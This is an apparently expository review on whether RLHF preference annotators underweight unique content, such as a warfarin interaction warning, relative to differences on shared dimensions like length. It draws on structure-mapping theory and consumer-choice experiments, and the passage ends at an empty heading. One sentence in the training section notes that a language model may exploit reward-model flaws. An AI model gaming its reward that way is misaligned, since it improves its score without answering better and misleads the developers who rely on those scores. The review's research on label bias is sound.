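# Alignable Attribute Bias in Human Preference Labels for Reward Models

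## How preference labels are made and where a bias could enter

Psychologists have observed that people choosing between two options tend to give more weight to attributes that both options have in some form, such as the academic reputation of two colleges, than to a fact about only one of them, such as the quality of its teaching. This tendency is called alignable attribute bias. People who judge the output of AI language models also choose between two options, and developers train new models on those choices. If these judges have the same bias, training could pass it on to the models.

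An annotator judges the responses, and a preference label records which one the annotator chose. Developers train a reward model on many of these labels to give any response a single score. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From a prompt to a label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes three stages of training. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well under the reward model. Developers use comparisons because ideal answers are slow to write, and because a quality such as tone or politeness often has no single correct version to imitate. Most people can also pick the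 better of two answers even when they couldn't write either.

Suppose a user asks a language model whether ibuprofen is a sensible choice for back pain. The model answers twice, and the responses differ because its word choice is partly random. Response A is 350 words long, with headings and a bulleted list, while Response B is a plain paragraph of 150 words. Both give the same correct maximum dose and advise taking the tablets with food. Only Response B warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a common blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding. The warning is correct, and it is the most important sentence in either response for a user who takes warfarin.

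The annotator sees A and B together and picks one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual scales. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Developers then discard most of this detail by reducing the rating to a win or loss before they train the reward model. Meta kept the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

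This kind of label is relative because, as Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be preferred to the one beside it, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record the annotator's reasons, so an annotator who read the warfarin warning, weighed it and still preferred A produces the same label as one who skimmed past it.

### From labels to scores

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, builds it up from a simple idea. Give each response a positive strength, and let its chance of winning be its share of the two strengths added together. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, the share becomes

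$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\right)}}$$

For a given prompt $x$, the model sets the log-odds that an annotator chooses A over B equal to A's score minus B's. The probability of choosing A is therefore 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by 1, and about 88% when A leads by 2. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation".

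The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the response's score $r$. For every labelled pair, developers compute a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. If 73 of 100 annotators choose Response A over Response B, the loss on that pair alone is lowest when A scores about one point higher than B, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

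Liu and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the response. The difference between two scores is then the same weighted sum of the differences between their features, and fitting the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on those differences. A feature with the same value in both responses contributes zero, so the label on this pair gives no information about the weights of the dose or the advice about food. The responses differ only in length, layout and the warning. The Bradley–Terry model represents each of these as a numerical difference, such as 350 against 150 for length and 0 against 1 for the warning, and does not distinguish a difference in length from a warning that only one response contains. A human annotator may well treat the two differently, and this is where the bias could enter.

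### From scores to a trained language model

In the last stage the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model writes responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

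Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The first term is the average score of the responses $y$ from $\pi$. The second is a penalty that grows as the output of $\pi$ drifts from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model and get no better at answering.

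The penalty slows this down but does not correct the scores. If a reward model rates headings slightly too high and drug warnings slightly too low, training pushes too hard toward headings and not hard enough toward warnings on every prompt where both are relevant.

### Three kinds of property

The vocabulary for comparing A with B comes from the psychology of similarity. *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (Gentner and Markman, 1994) separates commonalities from two kinds of difference. Here, a commonality is a property that both options have to the same degree. An alignable difference is a difference in value on a dimension that both options have. A nonalignable difference, also called a unique attribute, is a property of one option with no counterpart in the other.

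| Property | Response A | Response B | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | correct | correct, the same | commonality |
| Advice to take with food | yes | yes | commonality |
| Length | 350 words | 150 words | alignable difference |
| Layout | headings and a list | one paragraph | alignable difference |
| Warfarin warning | no counterpart | present | nonalignable difference |

*Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice* (Lindemann and Markman, 1996) illustrates the same terms with a dog and a cat. Both are pets, which is a commonality. The dog barks and the cat meows, which is an alignable difference because both make a noise. The dog fetches and the cat doesn't, which is a nonalignable difference.

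The warning could also be placed on a shared dimension, which is whether a response contains a warning. Gentner and Markman had to settle this question when they scored the differences their participants listed. They counted contrasting values as alignable (a hotel is expensive, a motel is cheap) and simple negations as nonalignable (you read a magazine, you do not read a kitten). They made an exception for absences that people generally store as part of their idea of a thing, such as a convertible's missing roof.

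By this rule, the warfarin warning is a nonalignable difference for most readers. If Response A had said that ibuprofen is safe with all other medicines, the difference would have been alignable, because the two responses would have taken different values on the same dimension. A pharmacist who looks for interactions in every answer about ibuprofen might also notice that Response A lacks the warning, much as other people would notice that a house lacks a roof. Whether a difference is alignable therefore depends partly on what the annotator expects to find, as well as on the two texts.

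### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that when an annotator compares two responses side by side, properties that both have to the same degree cancel out. The annotator would then give differences on shared dimensions more weight, relative to unique attributes (those only one response has), than their importance to the annotator warrants. The retained weight, λ, measures the size of this effect. It is the share of its full weight that a unique attribute keeps in the comparison, so a value of 1 means no bias.

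The prediction rests on structure-mapping theory, which holds that people compare two things by lining up what they share. Shared content matters only because it gives the annotator something to line up. An attribute present to the same degree in both responses favours neither, so the prediction is not that annotators reward what the responses have in common. Ignoring such an attribute is not an error, since it also cancels in the Bradley–Terry fit and a perfect judge would ignore it too. Any error would lie in how the annotator weighs the remaining differences.

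The hypothesis predicts that annotators give length too much weight, whether they prefer longer or shorter answers, so the longer response need not win. An annotator who likes thorough, tidy answers would give A full credit for its length and layout but B only partial credit for its warning, and A would win some comparisons it should lose. An annotator who likes brevity might correctly pick B, but for the poor reason that A is 200 words longer.

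### What would have to be true of annotators

Alignable attribute bias in annotators is a hypothesis carried over from research on choices between products and similar options. Lindemann and Markman had people choose between fictitious colleges and found that they mentioned unique facts less often than matching ones, even on topics that other participants had rated as important. The task is much like annotation, since people read two passages of text and choose one. But each description was six sentences long, the participants had no reason to doubt any of it, and the researchers analysed what people mentioned, not which college they picked.

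For the effect to carry over to preference labels, annotators would have to compare the responses part by part. Someone who reads A to the end, forms an overall impression, and then does the same with B has little reason to compare individual parts. Long responses could weaken or strengthen the effect. An annotator may lack the patience to match up 500 words of prose, and may therefore rely on length and layout, which can be compared at a glance.

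The annotator would also have to notice the warning, believe it, and still give it too little weight. Many people don't know what warfarin is or don't have time to check the claim. They may choose A too, but because they lack knowledge, and they would make the same mistake if they read B on its own. Annotators would also have to underrate unique content consistently. If half of them underrated it and half overrated it, much of the effect would average out as noise.

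Annotators may be open to this kind of influence. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled view and form a judgment on the spot from whatever is salient. The form of the comparison could easily sway an annotator with no prior idea of how much a drug warning matters. In one dataset of ratings, the same person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

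That instability is a different problem from alignable attribute bias. An annotator who discounts unique attributes may do so every time, and would then pass a consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons, especially those with a clear gap in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. The bias would matter most when the responses are similar in overall quality but differ in kind, as A and B do.

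### Why human labels still matter

Developers no longer use human labels in every part of training. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates tasks with a definite right answer, such as mathematics and executable code, from tasks with subjective criteria. Developers can reward correct results directly on tasks with a right answer, but for subjective tasks they still need a learned preference model, human feedback or a language model's verdict. In a newer method for open-ended tasks, an AI judge (a language model in place of a human annotator) scores a response on each criterion in a list, called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

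Written criteria also miss part of what people prefer. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million human judgments across 42 tasks. They compared models trained directly on the texts and judgments with models restricted to criteria that a program could check or a rubric could state. Such criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The judgments came from ordinary life, such as upvotes and paper acceptances, so the results support the need for human judgment but provide little evidence about side-by-side labelling.

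Some automated judges also depend on human labels. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to list the differences between two responses before it decides, and to treat length and formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. Its training data include HelpSteer3, a human-annotated dataset from 2025, and it discards every worked example whose verdict disagrees with the original label. If annotators had wrongly preferred Response A in the painkiller case, this filter would discard the examples that reached the correct verdict, even though the method seems well suited to that case.

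In fiction, *StoryAlign* (2026) points to a 2025 dataset of 43,827 human-labelled pairs as a foundation for training and testing reward models. Evaluation by human comparison is also now a business. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' responses, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies. Ghafouri and colleagues judge that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, though they allow that the data's role may shrink. Lambert notes that it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

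## How people match up two options when they compare them

The hypothesis about annotators depends on a more general claim that people comparing two things pay more attention to a property of one when it has a counterpart in the other. The evidence for this claim comes largely from studies in which psychologists asked people how similar two words, pictures or shapes were. Judging similarity is a different task from choosing, but people may well match up two things in the same way when deciding which is better.

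### Options as sets of features

The most influential early model has no counterparts in it. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described every object as a set of features. Similarity rises with the features that two objects share and falls with the features that only one of them has. By this rule, the letter E resembles F more than it resembles I, because E and F have more strokes in common. The formula, known as the contrast model, is

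$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the two ibuprofen responses, $A \cap B$ is the set of features that both have, $A - B$ is the set that only $a$ has, and $B - A$ is the set that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero or more and can vary with the task. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, $a$ can be more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$. For example, Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more like China than China was like North Korea.

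Suppose every feature has a prominence of 1, $\theta$ is 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both ½. The responses share two features (the dose and the advice about food). Only A has 350 words and headings, and only B has 150 words, a single paragraph and the warfarin warning. The similarity score is $2 - 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Deleting either the warning from B's set or the headings from A's set would raise the score by 0.5.

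The sets therefore don't show that "headings" and "a single paragraph" are two values of the same attribute, or that the warning has no counterpart in the other response. Tversky allowed a feature's prominence to depend on context, so a modeller could give the warning a lower value of $f$. But the model doesn't explain why the warning's prominence should depend on whether it has a counterpart.

### Lining up the parts

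Structure-mapping theory provides that explanation. Dedre Gentner proposed it in 1983 to explain analogies, such as the comparison of an atom to the solar system, and later extended it with Arthur Markman to ordinary similarity. Markman and Gentner (1993) tested it with pairs of drawings in *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*. In one pair, the first drawing shows a man giving food to a woman, and the second shows a woman giving food to a squirrel. According to the theory, a person comparing the two drawings does roughly the following.

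1. The person represents each drawing as parts and the relations between them: gives(man, woman, food) and gives(woman, squirrel, food).
2. The person matches the relations. Both drawings contain an act of giving.
3. The person matches the parts that fill the same role. The man goes with the second woman, since both give, and the first woman goes with the squirrel, since both receive. Each part can have only one partner.
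4. The match yields the commonalities and the alignable differences. Someone receives food in both drawings, but in one it is a woman and in the other a squirrel.
5. Anything without a role in the shared structure is left over. A dog asleep in the corner of one drawing would be a nonalignable difference.

People could instead match the two women to each other, because they look alike. The theory predicts that people who compare the whole scenes will usually prefer the match that preserves the larger connected system of relations, a preference called systematicity.

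To test this, an experimenter pointed to the first woman and asked which object in the other drawing went with her. The 48 students saw eight such pairs. Some rated how similar the two drawings were before answering, and others answered straight away. A control group studied each drawing alone for five seconds, to check whether familiarity alone had the same effect. The raters picked the squirrel more often, as Markman and Gentner had expected, on the theory that rating similarity would make them align the scenes. For annotation, this means that asking people to compare two options can itself change which parts they pair up.

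The five steps are a simplification. Gentner and Markman (1997) describe a computer program, the structure-mapping engine, that works from small matches to large ones. It first pairs all identical elements, even where the pairs contradict one another, then groups the pairs into consistent clusters, and finally merges the clusters into one or a few overall interpretations. People seem to work in a similar way. When they had to respond within about a second, they relied on matches between individual objects, but with more time they matched objects by role. Annotators usually have far longer than a second, but one who only glances at two long responses may not get past the first stage.

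### What happens to the leftovers

If comparison works this way, people should find differences more easily between similar things, because similar things share more structure within which they can differ. Markman and Gentner (1993) ran an early test of this in *Splitting the Differences*, asking people to list what pairs of words had in common and how they differed. People listed more alignable differences than nonalignable ones, and pairs with many commonalities also had many alignable differences.

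Gentner and Markman then gave 32 students a page of 40 word pairs, half of them similar (hotel and motel) and half dissimilar (magazine and kitten). The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as possible, starting with the easiest. In a second experiment, 24 students saw only similar pairs and another 24 saw only dissimilar ones, which ruled out the possibility that the similar pairs had just drawn more attention on a mixed page. On average, students listed the following numbers of differences.

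| Experiment and kind of difference | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First, alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
| First, nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Second, alignable | 15.63 | 11.54 |
| Second, nonalignable | 2.79 | 2.25 |

Students found it harder to list differences between dissimilar things, such as a kitten and a magazine, even though almost any fact about a kitten distinguishes it from a magazine. They listed more alignable differences for similar pairs, but the small changes in nonalignable differences were not statistically significant. The differences they listed for similar pairs were varied and included parts, function, size, location, power source, age and temperature.

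These counts measure which differences come to mind first when people have to write them down quickly, not how much weight a difference carries in a judgment. In 1996, Markman and Gentner examined weight more directly, using a drawing of an archer aiming at a target. One altered version added a bird elsewhere in the scene, and a second had the archer aiming at the bird. People judged the first version to be more like the original, so the bird mattered less when it had no role in the shared structure. Gentner and Markman point out that the second version also moved the target, which could have affected the result, and that another variant of the study avoided this problem.

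*The Effects of Alignability on Memory* (Markman and Gentner, 1997) tested recall using drawings that each contained two separate events. In one, a pig sprays mud on a tractor and enrages a farmer, while a helicopter blows over a hayloft. Some participants compared this drawing with one of a baby who makes a mess on a wall and angers an adult, so the pig corresponded to the baby and the helicopter had no counterpart. Others compared it with a scene in which a fan blows something over, so the helicopter corresponded to the fan and the pig had no counterpart.

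The 36 participants rated the similarity of ten pairs, then spent half an hour on something else. They were then shown a single object, such as the pig, and wrote down whatever they remembered of the drawing it came from. They recalled an average of 2.35 pieces of information when the object had been an alignable difference and 1.32 when it had been a leftover. Because the same object served in both roles, the gap can't come from some objects being more memorable than others.

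Leftover objects still prompted at least some correct recall on 37% of trials, compared with 55% for alignable objects, which suggests that people discount them only partly. An annotator can also reread both responses before choosing, so a weaker memory for the warning would matter less than it did in this study. It would matter most with long responses, where the annotator has to keep one in mind while reading the other.

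### A challenge from simple shapes

Estes and Hasson (2001), in *Structural Alignment in Similarity and Difference of Simple Visual Stimuli*, found that a nonalignable difference made two figures seem less alike than an alignable difference did. The theory predicts the reverse, other things being equal. Their standard figure was an arrangement of shapes, such as a square above a circle. One alternative kept the figure intact and added a black triangle beside it, a nonalignable difference. The others had no added shape but changed the colour of the circle, the arrangement of the shapes, or one of the shapes.

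People judged which of two alternatives was more like a standard figure. One alternative had an added triangle, and the other had a change in colour, arrangement or shape. In these comparisons, 74% chose the alternative with the changed colour, 69% the one with the changed arrangement, and 53% the one with the changed shape. The added triangle therefore reduced perceived similarity at least as much as any of these alignable changes.

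Estes and Hasson returned to the question in *The importance of being nonalignable* (2004) and found the same result with geometric figures. They accepted that alignable and nonalignable differences are distinct but rejected the claim that alignable ones weigh more. In a further experiment, the relative weight of a difference also changed with context.

Estes and Hasson had already noted in their 2001 report that the theory could be defended if people treat the number of shapes as a dimension, because two shapes against three would then be an alignable difference. They later argued against this explanation, but Jameson, Gentner and colleagues (2005), in *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons*, tested it by repeating the experiment with 37 students and asking for a reason after every choice. The original result held up, with 76% of choices going to the figure that had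 the same number of shapes as the standard. Students who mentioned number were more likely to make that choice (a correlation of 0.43). Those who mentioned the extra shape tended to choose the figure that contained it (a correlation of 0.38), as if they had noticed the shape and decided that it didn't matter much.

In a second experiment, Jameson and colleagues used richer figures, with nine shapes in a three-by-three grid. One alternative replaced a shape within the grid, and the other left the grid intact and added a tenth shape outside it. Students now chose the figure with the extra shape 81% of the time, as structure-mapping theory predicts, and only one of the 56 mentioned the number of shapes.

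The second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers predicted a reversal and found it. In the first, people gave their reasons after each choice, so some may be rationalisations, and the correlations are moderate. But the second experiment changed two things at once. The grid had more structure than a square above a circle, and a tenth shape is less noticeable than a third. Jameson and colleagues acknowledged this and were running further studies to separate the explanations.

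The two groups showed that a leftover can dominate a comparison when the options are simple and the extra item is conspicuous. Jameson and colleagues concede that alignable differences don't always dominate, giving the example of an elephant as the leftover and a flea as the alignable difference. This suggests that in annotation, the bias should be weak when two short responses differ by one striking sentence, and stronger when the responses are long and parallel and the unique content is a single line among many. Nobody in this exchange studied prose, so this prediction about annotators still needs to be tested.

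The reply also creates a problem for the theory. Any extra item changes the number of items, so a defender can always redescribe an unmatched item that counts against the theory as an alignable difference in number. The claim that alignable differences weigh more is testable only if researchers can say in advance which dimensions people will use.

### The warning and the reader's expectations

The same difficulty arises with the two responses about ibuprofen. Every text has a length and a layout, so a reader can always compare the responses on these, even without understanding the content. The warfarin warning in B has no counterpart in A unless the reader already has in mind a dimension such as "safety warnings", on which B scores high and A scores zero.

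This dependence on the reader is part of the theory. Gentner and Markman state that comparison operates on a person's current representations, and that predicting its outcome requires knowing that person's goals, context and background knowledge. Tversky similarly held that people extract an object's features from everything they know about it, depending on the task. A pharmacist may therefore give the warning its full weight while another annotator discounts it. The response beside B also matters because it determines whether a detail in B has a counterpart, as the pig did in one comparison but not in the other.

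Readers can also align the warning in a way that loses its content. They may notice only that B gives one more piece of advice than A, as the students noticed three shapes instead of two. In the experiments by Estes and Hasson, adding an oval had the same effect on similarity as adding a triangle. An annotator who counts points this way would give the warfarin warning the same credit as a reminder to drink water, so the warning would get too little weight even though the difference is alignable.

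Comparing two options can also change how people represent them. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, argue that the process of comparing two things helps determine the respects in which people compare them. According to structure-mapping theory, this can happen when a fact in one option connects to structure that both share, because people tend to project that fact onto the other option as a guess. In a 1991 study by Clement and Gentner, people read two analogous stories and made a prediction about the second. They were more than twice as likely to carry over a fact whose cause appeared in both stories as one whose cause did not. An annotator who reads the warning in B might therefore look for it in A and notice that it is missing. But the annotator might also assume without checking that A advises similar caution, which would erase B's advantage.

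This makes the hypothesis about annotators harder to test. A researcher who decides what was alignable after seeing the labels can make either result fit. If annotators give the warning full credit, the researcher can say that they already had a dimension for safety warnings, and if they underrate it, that they saw it as a feature with no counterpart in the other response. Tversky warned of the same problem in his own theory, since any test of its assumptions also tests the features that the researcher has assigned to the objects.

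An average also hides differences between annotators. Suppose that 40% of annotators have the dimension in mind and give the warning its full weight, and the other 60% give it half. The average retained weight is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. The average would be the same if every annotator discounted the warning by 30%, but teaching people to look for safety warnings might help that uniform group much more evenly than the mixed one.

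Researchers can avoid this circularity by finding out what readers expect before collecting any labels, or by adding a line to response A that makes the missing warning explicit. For the first approach, they could ask people to list what a good answer about ibuprofen should contain, and treat the warning as alignable for those who mention drug interactions. Asking a separate group with similar backgrounds would be better, because annotators who have just listed drug interactions will probably look for them in both responses.

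## What experiments on choice found about unique attributes

Experiments on choice avoid much of this circularity because the researchers decide beforehand which facts to give about both options and which to give about only one. In the best designs, some participants read a fact next to a matching fact about the other option, and others read the same fact without a match, so a difference in its influence can't come from the fact itself.

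### One test score in two roles

Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, had people compare pairs of students and predict how far apart their college grades would be. Both students had a score on one dimension, such as English skills. Each also had a score on a dimension that was blank for the other, such as quantitative aptitude for Student A and need to achieve success for Student B. For a judge who weighs the scores and adds them up, A's predicted lead is

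$$\text{lead} = w_E(E_A - E_B) + w_Q Q_A - w_N N_B + \text{constant}$$

Here $E$, $Q$ and $N$ are the scores for English, aptitude and need to achieve, and each $w$ is a weight that researchers can estimate by regression from many predictions. If a judge assumes that B's missing aptitude score is average, this changes only the constant and gives no reason to change $w_Q$. A consistent judge would therefore give aptitude the same weight whether one student or both had a score for it. The retained weight λ is a dimension's weight when only one student has a score for it, divided by its weight when both do. Slovic and MacPhillamy found that judges gave a dimension more weight when both students had a score for it, so λ was below 1.

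Over five experiments, Slovic and MacPhillamy cautioned people against overweighting the shared dimension, gave them "correct answer" feedback with rewards for accuracy, and gave all the dimensions the same average and spread to remove any confusion about scales. None of these measures helped. People who know about the bias and have money at stake may still show it, at least when they are combining test scores.

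### Choosing between descriptions in prose

In 1995, Markman and Medin asked people to choose between video games and justify their choices, which came closer to the task of annotators, who read prose. Gentner and Markman report that the justifications were more likely to contain alignable differences than nonalignable ones. Lindemann and Markman extended this work in a study of fictitious colleges. In one version, 32 participants typed a justification after each choice, and in another, 24 participants thought aloud while choosing. Everyone saw four pairs of colleges with two alignable and two nonalignable differences per pair, so each participant could mention at most eight differences of either kind.

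| Average number mentioned, out of eight | Alignable | Nonalignable |
|---|---|---|
| Written justifications | 2.94 | 1.81 |
| Thinking aloud | 5.96 | 3.66 |

People might use a unique fact when they choose but leave it out of a written justification because it is harder to defend. That probably doesn't fully explain why unique facts came up less often, because they were mentioned about 0.6 times as often as alignable ones both in the written version and when participants thought aloud. One participant compared the two colleges on access to professors and choice of majors and said they were "just really similar", but never mentioned that one had an excellent academic reputation and the other put a strong emphasis on teaching.

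That ratio of 0.6 is not an estimate of λ, because a fact can sway people who never mention it. Participants also read about an alignable topic such as housing twice, once in each description, but read about a unique topic only once. Repetition alone could have made the alignable topics come to mind more often.

Lindemann and Markman also asked 60 other people to rate how positive each statement about a college sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some saw the statements in matching pairs, and others saw only one statement from each pair. Unpaired statements averaged 5.49, compared with 4.95 for paired ones. Neutral statements averaged 4.04 when paired and 4.81 when unpaired, while positive statements averaged 5.86 and 6.17. The gap between positive and neutral statements therefore shrank from 1.82 points to 1.36, but this change was not statistically significant. In a later analysis of 12 of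 the 16 pairs, the gap halved from 2.22 to 1.11. However, the researchers had picked those pairs because people rated the two statements differently when they saw them together, which exaggerates the contrast.

If the same thing happens with model responses, labelers may give a response a fair amount of credit just for having a unique attribute, but the amount will depend too little on how good the attribute is.

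The order in which people see the options could also matter. Zhang and Markman (1998) found that a late brand competed better with one people already knew when it beat that brand on attributes both had than when it offered features of its own. An annotator who reads Response A before Response B is in a similar position, since they may judge B by the attributes they saw in A.

### Preferences that run in a circle

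Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, measured choices directly in a series of studies with about 3,000 people recruited at an airport and a science museum. They wrote sets of three options, A, B and C, and gave two of three attributes for each, so that every pair had exactly one attribute in common. On the attribute each pair shared, A was better than B, B was better than C, and C was better than A.

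Someone who follows the shared attribute every time will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Circular preferences like these are called intransitive, and a person who gave each option a single score and always picked the higher one could not produce them.

In three of the studies, each respondent made all three choices, mixed in with unrelated questions.

| Product | Respondents | Predicted circle | Reverse circle |
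|---|---|---|---|
| Portable computer | 94 | 26 (28%) | 1 |
| Yogurt | 142 | 20 (14%) | 0 |
| Cordless phone | 131 | 16 (12%) | 1 |

People who chose at random would complete the circle equally often in each direction, but the totals were 62 and 2, so carelessness can't explain the result. Most respondents did not complete a circle, but many of them may still have overweighted the shared attribute. A person who cares most about battery life will pick the longer-lasting computer whenever battery life is shown. Some respondents also probably remembered their earlier choices and tried to be consistent.

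In other studies, each person made only one choice per product. For computers, most people in all three groups chose the option that was better on the shared attribute: A beat B with 62% of the choices, B beat C with 64%, and C beat A with 79%. The same pattern appeared for yogurt, phones, health clubs and candidates for Congress. These results are weaker evidence on their own, because majority preferences can be circular even when each person's preferences are consistent. But they show that the effect occurs even when people have no earlier choices to remember.

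Kivetz and Simonson then tested several other explanations. One was that a table with gaps leads people to compare options row by row, so they rewrote the options as sentences, such as a computer that "has 166MHz speed and 3 hours of battery life". The circular preferences were about as strong as before. This gives some support for applying the finding to prose, though two short sentences are very different from two model responses.

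In another test, everyone studied all three options before learning which two were available. All respondents therefore had the same information about every attribute, and their choices still formed a circle. This addresses the possibility that people had guessed the missing values differently from pair to pair. It also answers much of the concern about repetition in the college study, because the amount of information about an attribute no longer depended on the pair.

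The most surprising test replaced the missing values with ones near the middle of each attribute's range. The preferences still formed a circle, but in the opposite direction. Respondents tended to pick the option that was better on two of the three attributes, even though it was worse on the one that had decided the choice before. Supplying the missing values had removed one distortion and apparently introduced another, with people counting the attributes on which each option won. Annotators might do the same if every difference between two responses were made explicit.

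People's stated reasons suggest how the shared attribute influences choice. When 115 museum visitors explained their choices in writing, they cited an attribute in 59% of cases if both options had a value for it and in 40% if only one did. They held a missing value against an option in 20% of cases when that option was worse on the shared attribute and in 10% when it was better. One respondent who didn't know the driving time to a health club called the time "very important", while another said that driving time was usually no problem. Kivetz and Simonson conclude that people form a tentative preference from the shared attribute and then interpret missing values in ways that support it. A second group of 64 people, who thought aloud, showed the same tendency.

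People had noticed the unique attributes. In a recall test, respondents correctly remembered which values were missing 97% of the time, and they recalled an exact value better when the other option had no value to match it. In Markman and Gentner's earlier study of drawings, however, people remembered less about objects without a counterpart. The tasks differ in many ways, but the recall test suggests that a unique attribute can lose weight even when people notice and remember it. An annotator may therefore give the warfarin warning too little credit even if they can repeat it word for word.

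The effect also carried over into later choices. In one study, 348 respondents made two choices in which only one attribute, the same both times, was described for both options. They then chose between two fully described options. These final choices differed by 26 percentage points for yogurt and 15 for computers, depending on which attribute had been shared earlier. With about ten minutes of unrelated tasks in between, the differences were 23 and 12 points, and the one for computers was no longer statistically significant. Annotators judge many pairs in a row, and they can compare length and layout in every pair. If the spillover works the same way in annotation, a long session would lead annotators to care more about both.

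### Who gives unique attributes more weight

The size of the effect depends on the person and the situation. Kivetz and Simonson asked 150 people to rate the importance of each attribute before they chose. The share who picked computer B over C fell from 64% to 43%, so the majority preferences for computers no longer formed a circle. For yogurt, one of the three majorities fell from 70% to an even split, but the overall estimate of intransitivity barely changed, from 29% to 28%. Rating importance first seems to reduce the effect somewhat, but less reliably than the computer result alone suggests.

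The researchers also gave 190 respondents a questionnaire on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the yogurt choice between C and A, 81% of the low scorers followed the shared attribute, compared with 40% of the high scorers. For computers and phones, one of the three majorities also disappeared among high scorers. In a separate study, people followed the shared attribute more often when they found the choice easy (68%) than when they found it difficult (57%). Quick, confident labels may therefore be more prone to the bias than hesitant ones.

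*Use of Alignable and Nonalignable Attributes in Decision Making*, by Xie, Mattila and Kerstetter, describes two earlier findings about when people use unique attributes. Zhang and Markman (2001) found that people who were more involved in a choice were more willing to do the extra work that unique attributes require. Malkoc, Zauberman and Ulu (2005) found that people choosing for the distant future think more abstractly than people choosing for the near future, and that this helps them use unique attributes.

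Abstract thinking may also explain a result on regulatory orientation, which is whether someone mainly wants to avoid losses (prevention) or achieve gains (promotion). In four studies, Sun, Keh and Lee (2019, *Shaping Consumer Preference Using Alignable Attributes*) found that prevention-oriented consumers, who tend to think more concretely, relied more on alignable attributes, while promotion-oriented consumers were more influenced by unique ones. An annotator who fears losing work over a disputed label has good reason to be prevention-oriented, but nobody in these studies was in that position.

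Expertise may matter even more. Nam, Wang and Lee (2012), in *The Difference Between Differences*, found that experts sought out unique attributes and relied on them more than on alignable ones when choosing between brands. Novices also used a unique attribute more when the researchers increased their motivation or taught them more about the product. These results fit better with the idea that unique attributes are hard to evaluate, and that people use them when they can evaluate them, than with a fixed bias in how people compare options. The results also seem to conflict with the failure of warnings and rewards in 1974, unless those gave people a reason to try harder but no better way to judge an isolated score.

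The question people answer can reverse the effect. In an experiment on causal explanations, 93 people read paragraphs about Mike and Carl, two employees of a music shop. Some had to explain why Mike handled customers so much better than Carl, which is a difference of degree. Others had to explain why Mike, but not Carl, had decided to buy into the business, which is a single event. Everyone rated the same explanation, that Mike had worked with the owner. The paragraphs either included how much Carl had worked with the owner or left this out.

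People rated the explanations from 1 to 7, and the scores were averaged over this story and a similar one about students. The difference of degree scored 6.13 when the text covered both people and 5.29 when it covered only one. The single event scored higher when the text covered only one person (5.57) than when it covered both (4.72). A follow-up with 91 people suggested that they were matching causes of degree to outcomes of degree, and yes-or-no causes to yes-or-no outcomes, so alignability may not have been responsible. Asking annotators "which response is better?" may therefore favour differences of degree, such as length. A yes-or-no question, such as whether either response could lead to harm, might draw attention to the warning.

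### When unique features decide the choice

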